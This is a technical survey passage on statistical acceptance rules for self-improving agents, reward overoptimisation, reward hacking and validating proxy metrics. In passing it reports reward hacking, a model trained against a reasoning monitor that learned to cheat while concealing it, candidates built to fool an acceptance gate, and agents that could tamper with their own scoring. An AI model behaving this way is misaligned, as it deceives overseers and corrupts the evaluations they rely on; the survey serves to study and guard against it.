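An update can raise the average score and still break things that used to work. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a rule that counts these losses more heavily. Let w be the number of questions that only the candidate gets right, and l the number that only the incumbent gets right. SAGE accepts the candidate if it meets three conditions:

- w is greater than λ × l, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a loss.
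- A one-sided binomial test shows that wins make up significantly more than λ / (1 + λ) of the disagreements.
- The losses are no more than a set share of the questions that the incumbent got right.

With λ = 1, 12 wins and three losses give a p-value of 0.018, so this candidate would pass the binomial test at the 5% level but would fail PACE. SAGE can be less strict because it tests the result only once, after all the questions. With λ = 2, the p-value is 0.21 and the candidate fails.

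The paper tests SAGE with four language models on five benchmarks, using the same system to propose edits and changing only the acceptance rule. On LiveMath, a test of advanced mathematics, edits accepted under the simple rule caused a DeepSeek model to fail 36.5% of the questions it had been getting right. Under SAGE, accepted edits caused no such failures, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison alone, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these scores, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

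SAGE's significance test has the same limitation as PACE. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE's test controls the error for one fixed pair of versions, but not over a run that reuses the same questions.

### Limiting the chance of any mistake

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. They aim to limit the chance of wrongly accepting even one change in the whole run, for example to 5%.

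To do this, the team divides the 5% among all the tests it will ever run. One method gives the kth test an error rate of

0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5%, however long the run. Failed attempts count too, so the team cannot reset the budget by starting again. Using PACE's bets, a candidate would need 10 straight wins on the first test, 19 on the tenth and 31 on the hundredth, instead of eight every time.

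The method also requires new questions to confirm an improvement. The team may use old questions to develop and choose a candidate, but it must freeze the candidate before drawing the new ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a guarantee for agents under a similar condition, that evaluation material stays separate from the material used to generate candidates.

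Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions and picked the one that did best on a development set. They then compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

| | Gain on development images | Gain on confirmation images | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | Accept |
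| Round 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | Keep the incumbent |

The small gain in the second round disappeared on the confirmation images. Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with four hours of training in total. Confirmation would take much longer for an agent that needs several minutes per task.

The stricter guarantee also means missing more real improvements. In four sets of simulated runs, Wu and colleagues compared their rule with one that, like PACE, allows each candidate a 5% error rate. Their rule made at least one false acceptance in about 0.2% of runs, against 3.4% to 4.0% for the per-candidate rule, but it used more evaluations and ended with a lower score in all four sets. At least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were accepting updates with no effect, so the stricter rule prevented very little harm. An update with a modest real gain had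 a 29% chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but under 5% at the level the stricter rule sets for the tenth test.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this method and describes the same trade-off. Sengupta warns that the gate may keep rejecting changes indefinitely, and notes that nobody has proved the error limit holds when the agent generates its own proposals and so changes the data it is judged on. Sengupta left the gate out of the live software engineering tests because it took too long to run.

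### Limiting the share of bad updates

A team that can tolerate an occasional bad update can instead limit the share of accepted updates that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a rule for this called TRUST. It limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a chosen margin. In the main experiments, the limit was 30% and the margin was 10 points.

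TRUST also uses bets and an error budget, but each acceptance makes the next one easier. With a 30% limit and the budget split equally over 30 rounds, a first-round candidate's evidence must reach 100. After two acceptances the requirement falls to about 33, because one mistake among three accepted updates is a smaller share than one out of one. A language model can adjust each candidate's share of the budget based on how promising the candidate looks, and poor adjustments may waste the budget but do not break the guarantee.

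The margin makes acceptance even easier. TRUST requires evidence only that the candidate is not 10 points worse, not that it is better, so even ties count in the candidate's favour. With bets of one half and no reused questions, a candidate that ties with the incumbent 86 times in a row would pass. The guarantee also allows small losses to accumulate. Ten updates that each lose 2 points would lower the score by 20 points, and none would count as an error.

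Unlike PACE and SAGE, TRUST explicitly allows for reused questions. It requires stronger evidence the more likely the next question is to be an old one, and the higher the setting β, which represents how much reuse makes a candidate look better than it is. The guarantee assumes that this allowance is large enough. With the β used in the main experiments, that means assuming that a candidate that is really 10 points worse still looks at least 8 points worse, on average, on old questions.

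That may be optimistic if the proposing model sees the questions the agent failed. Writing the answers to five of them into the prompt would add 2.5 points on a pool of 200 questions, which is more than the 2-point allowance. Gao and colleagues give no method for choosing the right value of β from data. In one of their settings, the share of accepted updates that did not improve the agent was 23% with no allowance, 10% with the standard allowance and zero with three times the standard.

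### What each rule missed

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with the other rules on three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. Each setting had 200 validation questions and 300 separate test questions. The table shows averages over the six settings. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine use different formulas for the uncertainty of a score.

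| Rule | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the score rose | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.11% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 2.78% is a measured result. The guarantee is only that at most 30% of accepted updates will be at least 10 points worse. The measured result is also based on very few mistakes, since TRUST accepted unhelpful updates in only two of its 30 runs and PACE in one. The difference between them could easily be chance.

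Nearly half of the updates the simple rule accepted did not help, but its final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's on average and was higher in two of the six settings. It accepted many more real improvements, which made up for most of the damage. The statistical rules had a clearer advantage in stability. The largest drop from an earlier high point averaged 5.0 points per run under the simple rule, compared with less than 0.1 under TRUST and PACE.

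The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor result is due more to the formulas than to the error budget. With 200 questions and a total error budget of 5%, the Hoeffding formula requires a lead of more than 19 points on the first test and almost 28 on the tenth. If answers are simply right or wrong and the two versions disagree on 10% of the questions, an exact paired test requires only 5 points on the first and 8 on the tenth. Wu and colleagues used the exact paired test for their image classifier, but it does not apply directly to the partly graded scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

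| Rule | What it limits | What it assumes about old questions |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting each candidate that is no better | Reuse does not favour the candidate |
| SAGE | The same, plus the share of solved questions an update breaks | Reuse does not favour the candidate |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | The final test uses fresh draws |
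| TRUST | The share of accepted updates that are worse by a set margin | Reuse adds no more than a set allowance |

If a team can easily reverse a bad update, limiting the share of mistakes is usually better than trying to prevent every one. Trying to prevent every mistake makes sense when a single bad update could do lasting damage and the team can run large tests. In either case, the team can use fewer fresh questions by screening candidates on the old test and confirming only the promising ones on new questions. It should also hide the confirmation questions and their scores from the model that proposes the changes.

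### What the agent must not be able to change

All these rules assume that the agent cannot alter the test. An agent that can edit its own code could also change the scoring program, read the confirmation questions or reset the record of how much error budget it has used. Wu and colleagues therefore keep these parts in a protected layer that no candidate can modify. If the team wants to change the scoring method, it needs a new argument that the guarantee still holds.

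*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that a system also has to limit how flexible it can become. Its example is a classifier that separates points on a line with a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of degree 39 can fit any labels on 40 points, even random ones. Each increase may improve results on the available data, while the classifier becomes less likely to work on new data.

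They prove that such a system can keep learning reliably from limited data, whatever the data look like, only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could reach. They propose accepting a candidate only if it improves by a set margin on independent validation data and its flexibility stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. The proof covers standard prediction problems with unchanging data, so it does not directly apply to language model agents. Limiting the length of an agent's prompt or memory would serve a similar purpose by leaving less room to store test answers.

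### A reliable gain on the wrong measure

Suppose an automatic judge prefers longer answers, and a candidate differs from the incumbent only in writing longer answers. If the judge favours the candidate in 70% of the cases where it has a preference, PACE will typically accept the candidate after about 40 such cases. Fresh questions would not prevent this, and a larger test would make acceptance more certain, because the candidate is better by the judge's standard.

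The same would be true of the other rules. They protect a team from mistaking noise in the proxy for a gain, but they cannot show that the proxy measures the target. A live trial of GPT-4o favoured the sycophantic update. If the users in the trial really preferred it, repeating the trial with new users and a stricter threshold would have led to the same decision.

The error rates in the experiments have this limitation too. Gao and colleagues counted an update as an improvement if it raised the benchmark score on separate questions. On HotpotQA, one of their three benchmarks, that score measures how closely an answer and its supporting evidence match a reference. An update that improved the match but made the answers less useful to people would have counted as an improvement.

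## When the candidates have been optimised against the proxy

A proxy can agree closely with the target on ordinary candidates and still fail on candidates optimised to score well on it. The team is then choosing from a different population of candidates than the one it used to check the proxy.

Suppose an answer's quality is 100 − (L − 400)²/1600, where L is its length in words, and the proxy gives longer answers higher scores.

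| Candidates | Average lengths | Quality | Proxy's ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the proxy | 100, 200, 300 | 44, 75, 94 | 100% |
| After training on the proxy | 500, 600, 700 | 94, 75, 44 | 0% |

No test on the first three candidates could have revealed the problem, because longer answers really are better in that range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate this kind of failure, and describes seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

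### When one reward can safely replace another

The safest proxy would never put two policies in the opposite order to the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

B has a higher average proxy reward than A, and a lower average true reward.

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties do not count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy may miss some real differences.

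The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Each room has a true value, and the proxy gives the robot points for cleaning it.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy points | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone outscores bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom outscore kitchen alone |

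Leaving out one room is harmless, but not two. Giving each room equal points works until the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

In the table, the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room on only some days, even the proxy in the top row can rank two policies in the wrong order. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point a day. Cleaning the attic every other day and the kitchen every day earns an average of 0.5 proxy points and 1.5 true points a day.

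Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour leaves the average proxy reward unchanged and lowers the average true reward. Adding a little more of the behaviour the proxy rewards then raises the proxy average while the true average still falls. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy reward does not prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible within it.

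For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a useful unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true ranking. A team choosing among eight finished checkpoints has a finite set, whereas training adjusts probabilities continuously. This is a reason to expect less trouble from selection than from training, but the theorem does not guarantee that the team's own proxy is unhackable.

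The definition is strict, as its inventors acknowledge. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it includes reversals that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable because one possible policy is to neglect the dishes and solve climate change. Optimising a hackable proxy could therefore do harm, but won't necessarily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the optimised one and the one it started from. An acceptance decision also compares two policies, a candidate and the incumbent, so the proxy misleads the team only if it ranks the worse one higher.

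### How the target rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a policy against each one by best-of-n sampling and by PPO.

They tracked how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised policy gives. For best-of-n it is

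KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 1,000, that is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL | d | True gain (best-of-n) |
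|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with n throughout the table, since the highest proxy score among 60,000 answers is at least as high as the highest among 147. A team that saw only the proxy score would keep increasing n.

The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

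Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because part of every gain in the proxy score would then be real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to the shift in population. As optimisation continues, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell less. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

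The experiment probably understates the problem. It used another reward model as the ground truth, so it leaves out every case in which human raters prefer an answer that does not serve them well.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The same pattern occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The PPO formula fitted these results with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The rise and fall of the true score is therefore better established than its exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

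Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

More optimisation can still help while K is below log M. Once K exceeds log M, the data contain no further information about which answers are best. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The rule also limits best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1 for large n, so a team that doubles its preference data can justify at most about twice as many samples per prompt.

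The rule was tested with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain, plain log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The evidence that peak gain grows slowly with M is therefore much clearer than the evidence for taking the square root of log M, although the larger proxies did favour the square root.

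Each of these gains is the highest across the tested amounts of optimisation, and finding it required the true scores. A team without true scores would often stop optimising too early or too late and gain less. The experiments also used only answers picked or reweighted from a fixed model, so they do not show whether the rule holds for PPO.

### Selecting with a test or training on it

Suppose that 10% of the models a developer could train are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the developer intends. A test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, it will need to train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

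The developer could instead add the test to the training signal. If a small change would make a misaligned model pass, training may make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Nearly every model would then pass, and a model that passed would have only a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

Selection won't reliably find an aligned model if the test or the set of candidates is poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

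There is a case for training on the test anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio of pass rates, but it may also produce more aligned models to begin with.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
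| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training that only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training that helps somewhat | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Training that helps a lot | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the bottom row, the test is no longer useful as a test, but the developer has a better chance of ending up with an aligned model. Training on the proxy is most attractive early on, while the model is too weak to fake the result and its behaviour is still taking shape. It is also more attractive when full training runs are expensive. In the top row, a developer that can afford only three runs has a 45% chance that at least one will pass.

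These percentages are invented, and a developer rarely knows which row describes its situation. One experiment shows that the ratio can fall. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the reasoning. The essay still argues for training on some proxies, and suggests that sufficiently strong and varied ones may be safe.

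The 50% figure for selection assumes that the test had no influence on the candidates. In practice, developers look at why a model failed and try again. Suppose they patch and retest each model that fails, and each patch gives the model a fresh chance of passing but never fixes misalignment. With up to five tests per model, a model that passes has a 21% chance of being aligned. With up to 20 tests, the chance is 11%, barely better than with no test. Overlap between the test and the training signal, as with the thumbs-up clicks for GPT-4o, has a similar effect.

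The candidates also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's training methods work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, there is a 50% chance that it is aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Candidates from one team usually share data, methods and assumptions, so the number of failures before a pass matters.

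### Ranking candidates by their training reward

The reward a candidate reached in training is the most convenient score to use, but it is also the one that training optimises most directly. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, tested whether this reward predicts benchmark accuracy after training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on seven selections of mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. The correlation between training reward and benchmark accuracy was −0.18 across individual runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven selections.

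Some selections depended on how strongly a problem activated 46 attention heads, parts of the network that the researchers had linked to reasoning. LIMR is an earlier selection of olympiad problems. The last column is the plain average of the paper's scores on its five main benchmarks.

| Training problems | Training reward | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME 2024 (competition) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
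| LIMR | 0.775 | 85.4 | 15.4 | 46.2 |
| Middle activation | 0.485 | 83.5 | 17.1 | 45.6 |
| Random | 0.470 | 83.8 | 16.5 | 45.2 |
| Highest activation | 0.362 | 84.3 | 16.6 | 45.7 |
| Highest activation of randomly chosen heads | 0.296 | 85.7 | 15.8 | 45.7 |
| Lowest activation | 0.265 | 85.8 | 14.9 | 46.0 |
| All problems | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 44.6 |

The paper states that the selection with the lowest reward generalised best, but its figures contradict this. Training on all the problems gave both the lowest reward and the lowest average accuracy of the seven. The claim refers to the selection with the lowest activation, which had the second-lowest reward and did best on GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

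The near-zero correlation is also uncertain. When scores are averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation across the seven selections is about +0.5, and the selection with the highest reward has the highest average by a fraction of a point. Seven averages are too few to distinguish +0.5 from zero, and with about 29 runs, −0.18 is also consistent with no relationship. Chen, Jiao and colleagues used three to five runs per selection and one family of models.

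Even so, each model earned its reward on its own set of problems, so a high reward may only mean that those problems were easy for it. Training reward can show whether a run is making progress, but comparing candidates requires a common test that none of them trained on.

### When the candidate can anticipate the decision

An agent that improves itself can propose updates designed to win approval from the program that judges them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call this program a gate and ask what it could guarantee. They want it to accept every real improvement and reject all other updates.

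They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can do both for every possible program. Suppose that a program's true score is 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the incumbent scores 0. The candidate works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on itself and the incumbent.
2. If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1.

The candidate is no better than the incumbent if the gate accepts it, but a real improvement if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem ensures that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

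A gate that makes random decisions and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The proof does not cover a gate that consults a person.

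Time limits restore both guarantees, but only for a weaker score. If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever there is one among them. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

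The time-limited score can still drift away from the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each answer one more task quickly, give up one task entirely, and leave the rest slow but correct. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Update | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
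| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate counts slow answers as failures, so the measured score rises every time in this series, without any attempt to deceive the gate. A stricter acceptance rule to rule out luck would not help, because each gain in the measured score is real.

A worst-case proof shows that for every gate some bad candidate exists, but not that a language model would produce one, or how often. The impossibility result also has little direct bearing on working systems, nearly all of which have time limits. The researchers acknowledge that, for accepting or rejecting single candidates, it is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what other programs do.

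The drift result is closer to practice because it applies to systems with time limits. But it too is a constructed example that has not been tested by experiment, and it starts from an unlikely agent that solves every task, always too slowly. It shows that a series of updates isn't necessarily an improvement, even if each one passed a reliable test, but how fast real agents drift would have to be measured.

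### Checks for an optimised candidate

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that proxies are much more useful for evaluation if training has not used them, so a developer should keep some for evaluation and train on the others. The held-out proxy should make different mistakes from the one used in training. Two reward models built on the same base model and preference data may both overrate the same bad answers, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. A panel of human raters or a test with checkable answers complements a reward model better than another reward model does.

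*Monitoring the gap.* The team can score saved checkpoints with both proxies, then subtract each proxy's score for the starting policy and divide by the spread of its scores on that policy's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton treat the gap between the proxy and the true score as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy. A growing gap alone is no reason to stop, as these invented figures show.

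| Checkpoint | Gain on the training proxy | Held-out gain if the proxy is only noisy | Held-out gain under overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The gap widens in both cases. The warning sign is a held-out score that levels off or falls while the training proxy keeps rising. If the team is unsure where the peak is, it should stop early, because the curve is nearly flat near the peak. Under the best-of-n formula, a policy that has gone three-quarters of the distance d to the peak has 94% of the maximum gain.

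The team should decide in advance how many times it will consult the held-out proxy, and count every retest of a patched candidate toward that limit. Each time the team uses a score to decide what to try next, the held-out proxy becomes a little more like a training signal. Once the team reaches the limit, it needs new questions or a different proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that dividing the same total amount of PPO training into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh preference data, would add βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

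A series of small updates also needs an occasional comparison with a much older version, under looser limits than the routine test. Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating occasionally with a larger time budget. In their ten-task example, one such test would show that the agent had fallen from ten correct answers to five.

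## Checking a proxy against past releases and live trials

A team that has been updating a model for years has usually measured some of its changes thoroughly, in live trials with users or in full human evaluations. It can test a proxy against those results by scoring the same changes with it and checking whether the proxy favoured the ones that helped.

### Ranking proxies on an archive of past changes

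For each past change, the team calculates how much the change moved the target and each candidate proxy. It then measures how well each proxy's movements agree with the target's, for example by rank correlation, and uses the proxy that agrees best. Suppose a team has records of four changes and is considering two proxies.

| Past change | Effect on the target | Effect on a judge's score | Effect on thumbs-up clicks |
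|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The judge's score orders five of the six pairs of changes correctly and thumbs-up clicks order only three, so the team would choose the judge.

The method compares the effects of changes because a correlation between two measurements across users can be misleading. Users who often click thumbs-up may also be the most loyal, but a change that produces more clicks won't necessarily make users more loyal.

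Large online companies use such archives to choose metrics for their experiments. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 262 randomised experiments on a consumer platform. Provenzano works at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and the study concerns a shop's metrics, not the training of AI models. The target was profit during each experiment and the following four weeks, and the 69 candidate proxies were 14 individual metrics and 55 combinations of them. A developer who compares proxies across past model updates faces the same statistical problems, probably with far fewer experiments.

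### Error that the proxy and the target share

Each experiment shows a change to one random group of customers and not to another. If the first group happens to contain more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its profit will look higher even if the change did nothing. The proxy and the target then seem to agree because they share the same luck. In terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together,

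observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the sampling errors.

Several companies have developed methods to estimate and subtract the second term. Provenzano uses two proxies to show why this can make a ranking worse.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of the sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
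| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and the observed covariances rank it first. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, and keeps A first. But a team has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. The subtraction leaves that uncertainty unchanged and cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. If the estimated lead has a standard error of 0.4, the team ranks A first 98% of the time without the correction and 69% of the time with it. To get back to 98% with the correction, it would need 16 times as many experiments.

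The example depends on the better proxy also having more shared error. If A's shared error were 0.2 and B's were 0.9, the observed covariances would be 1.2 and 1.7. The uncorrected ranking would then put B first no matter how many experiments the team ran, and only the correction could fix the order.

To find out which case applied to the archive, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two random halves, then compared the proxy's effect in one half with the effect on profit in the other. The halves contain different customers, so their random errors are independent and this measure of agreement contains no shared error. Proxies with more shared error tended to have better true agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). That interval is too narrow because most of the candidates combine the same 14 metrics. For the 14 metrics alone, the correlation was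 0.50, and the interval included zero.

Provenzano then simulated archives of 262 experiments with similar properties, in which the correct ranking was known.

| Correction | Ranking accuracy | Share of the five best proxies found |
|---|---|---|
| For noise in the proxy only | 85% | 52% |
| None | 82% | 67% |
| Statistical model of the true effects | 72% | 35% |
| Shared error removed completely | 65% | 21% |

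The third method gave almost unbiased estimates of each proxy's true correlation with the target, but it ranked the proxies less accurately than making no correction. An error that affects all the proxies similarly does not change their order, but extra noise in each estimate does. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, and nearly every correction beat it.

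### How much evidence an archive contains

A large archive can depend on a few experiments, because those with unusually large effects dominate a correlation. Let d be the distance between the proxy's effect in one experiment and its average effect. The effective number of experiments is

(Σd²)² / Σd⁴.

If every experiment has the same d, this effective number equals the actual number of experiments. If 99 experiments have a d of 1 and one has a d of 10, the hundred together carry the weight of about four. In Provenzano's archive, 262 experiments carried the weight of about ten for the median proxy. For 61 of the 69 proxies, the experiment with the most influence on the result was one of the same two.

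The target was also very noisy. Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects came from real differences between the changes, compared with 76% for the median proxy. At that level of noise, none of the methods that completely removed the shared error outperformed the uncorrected method, even with 1,000 simulated experiments. When real differences accounted for 60% of the variation in the target, one of them began to outperform it at 262 experiments. Measuring the target better can therefore matter as much as having more past experiments.

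Testing the chosen proxy on new experiments does not remove the chance error that the proxy and profit share when both are measured on the same customers, though it is still a sensible precaution. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the archive and tested the rankings on the other half. There, a change counted as shipped if it significantly raised the proxy, and the proxy's payoff was the average effect of its shipped changes on profit. Each ranking method's score was the correlation between its ranking of the proxies and their payoffs. The uncorrected method scored 0.562 when the proxy and profit were measured on the same customers, but 0.249 when they were measured on separate groups.

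The inflation comes from using the same customers to decide which changes to ship and to measure the benefit. Even if no change has any real effect, a proxy sometimes rises significantly by chance, and the customers who caused the rise tend to have spent more too. For the median proxy, shipping such changes would have appeared to raise profit by 0.83 standard errors. A developer makes this mistake if it ships an update because users in a trial clicked thumbs-up more often, then reports those users' satisfaction as the benefit. The same thing happens offline when a judge and human raters score the same sampled answers, since a lucky set of answers raises both scores.

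On separate customers, the methods mostly ranked in the order the simulation predicted. Removing the shared error completely scored 0.124, about half the score without correction. But no method differed from the uncorrected one by a statistically significant amount, and all the real data came from one platform. The simulations were built to resemble that platform's archive, so they are not evidence that other archives are similar. Provenzano advises teams to check their own archives by calculating the effective size, repeating the split-half test, and scoring proxies on new experiments with separate customers.

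Most developers' archives of past releases will effectively be too small to check a proxy against. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o, for example, would make a tiny archive. Adding the small adjustments behind each update would enlarge it, but would not show what happens when several adjustments are combined in one model.

An archive can also be incomplete in a way that favours the proxy in use. If a team runs live trials only for updates that did well offline, it never learns whether users would have preferred the rejected ones. The team could occasionally trial an update that narrowly failed the offline tests, if it passed the safety checks.

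### Faults in the reference outcome

Archive validation relies on the target's measurements being correct on average. If those measurements favour the wrong changes, the method will select a proxy with the same fault. Benchmarks are a convenient reference for coding models because a program does the grading, but the grades can be wrong.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test. In each task, a model gets a description of a real software problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

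| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the tests cover all three problems that the original fix solved, but the description mentions only one.

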